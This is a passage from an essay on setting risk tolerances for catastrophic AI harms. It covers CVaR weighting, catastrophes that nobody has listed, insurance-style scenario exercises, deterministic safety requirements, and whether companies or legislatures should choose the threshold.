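A level of 0.40 and a range of 0.25 to 0.985 may seem far too exact for a danger that nobody has observed. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may give only a very broad plausible range, with no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a numerical minimum standard for biological risk. Even for ordinary cybercrime, they use an estimate of $500 billion a year in current global damage, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

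The hypothetical regulator can reply that its decision stays the same across probabilities that differ by a factor of ten, but this reply works only if the range is moderate. If the probability of catastrophe could be as low as 0.01 per cent, the rule costing 0.002 L would need a level of at least 0.975 for the lowest probability and no more than about 0.985 for the highest. Nobody has a reason to choose a level from such a narrow band. The regulator should then report that the decision depends mainly on the probability and that choosing a level won't resolve it.

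Refusing to state numbers doesn't remove the uncertainty either. A company with only a capability threshold has still decided that its safeguards are good enough, and Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit tolerance makes it easier to see if the company later weakens its standards. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety. Whoever sets the margin should say where it enters the calculation, because tripling the probability and then choosing a level that adds another factor of three produces a ninefold margin.

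### Catastrophes that nobody has listed

No CVaR level can make up for catastrophes missing from the model. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider such omissions the central problem in analysing the risks of advanced AI, because many possible harms have never happened and no one has thought of them.

Suppose analysts have listed scenarios with a total probability of 0.5 per cent and believe they have missed others with about the same total probability. A level of 0.50 would raise the total to the intended 1 per cent by doubling the weight on the listed scenarios. The analysts would then spend too much on defences that stop only those scenarios, and too little on general measures such as the ability to shut systems down. A separate entry of 0.5 per cent for unlisted catastrophes would represent their belief better. Its size would be a guess, but readers could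 see and challenge it.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to reduce the number of catastrophes that nobody has imagined. Their model is American terrorism insurance, where the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. For AI, one group would write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and damage of each. The two groups would work independently and repeat the exercise regularly. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency, since underwriters can reject a detailed scenario as implausible. The exercise can't show how many catastrophes remain unimagined.

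Some safety rules don't need a complete list of what could go wrong. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which demand a guarantee in specified circumstances, however likely or unlikely those circumstances are. If a system has no means of making an irreversible payment, its owner doesn't have to imagine every way it might be tricked into making one. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot yet offer strong guarantees of this kind for advanced AI, because they don't understand well enough how their systems work internally.

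### Who may choose the level

Companies currently set most of their own thresholds. They know their systems best, but they also gain from releasing them, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of risk tolerance to policymakers and democratic deliberation. In their arrangement, developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits that society has already set. Raman and colleagues also want a range of groups to help set thresholds.

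Legislators can decide how much to spend on removing a stated danger, and experts can work out the weighting that follows. Legislators then don't need the expertise to choose between 0.40 and 0.95 themselves, which a company might object that they lack.

National legislatures have a more serious problem, because allowing a dangerous system in one country could expose people in other countries and people not yet born, none of whom elected the legislature. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum standards that companies may exceed. Governments could agree on a similar minimum and let more cautious countries be stricter at home. But stricter rules at home would not protect those countries from a catastrophe that began in a country that only met the minimum.

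Some people will think that no level could entitle anyone to impose a risk of extinction on others. This is a strong objection to a cap, because a cap permits any risk below it. The objection is weaker when CVaR is used to choose between ways of reducing an existing danger. A government with a limited safety budget has to decide which reductions to fund first, and it can do so without accepting the danger that remains.
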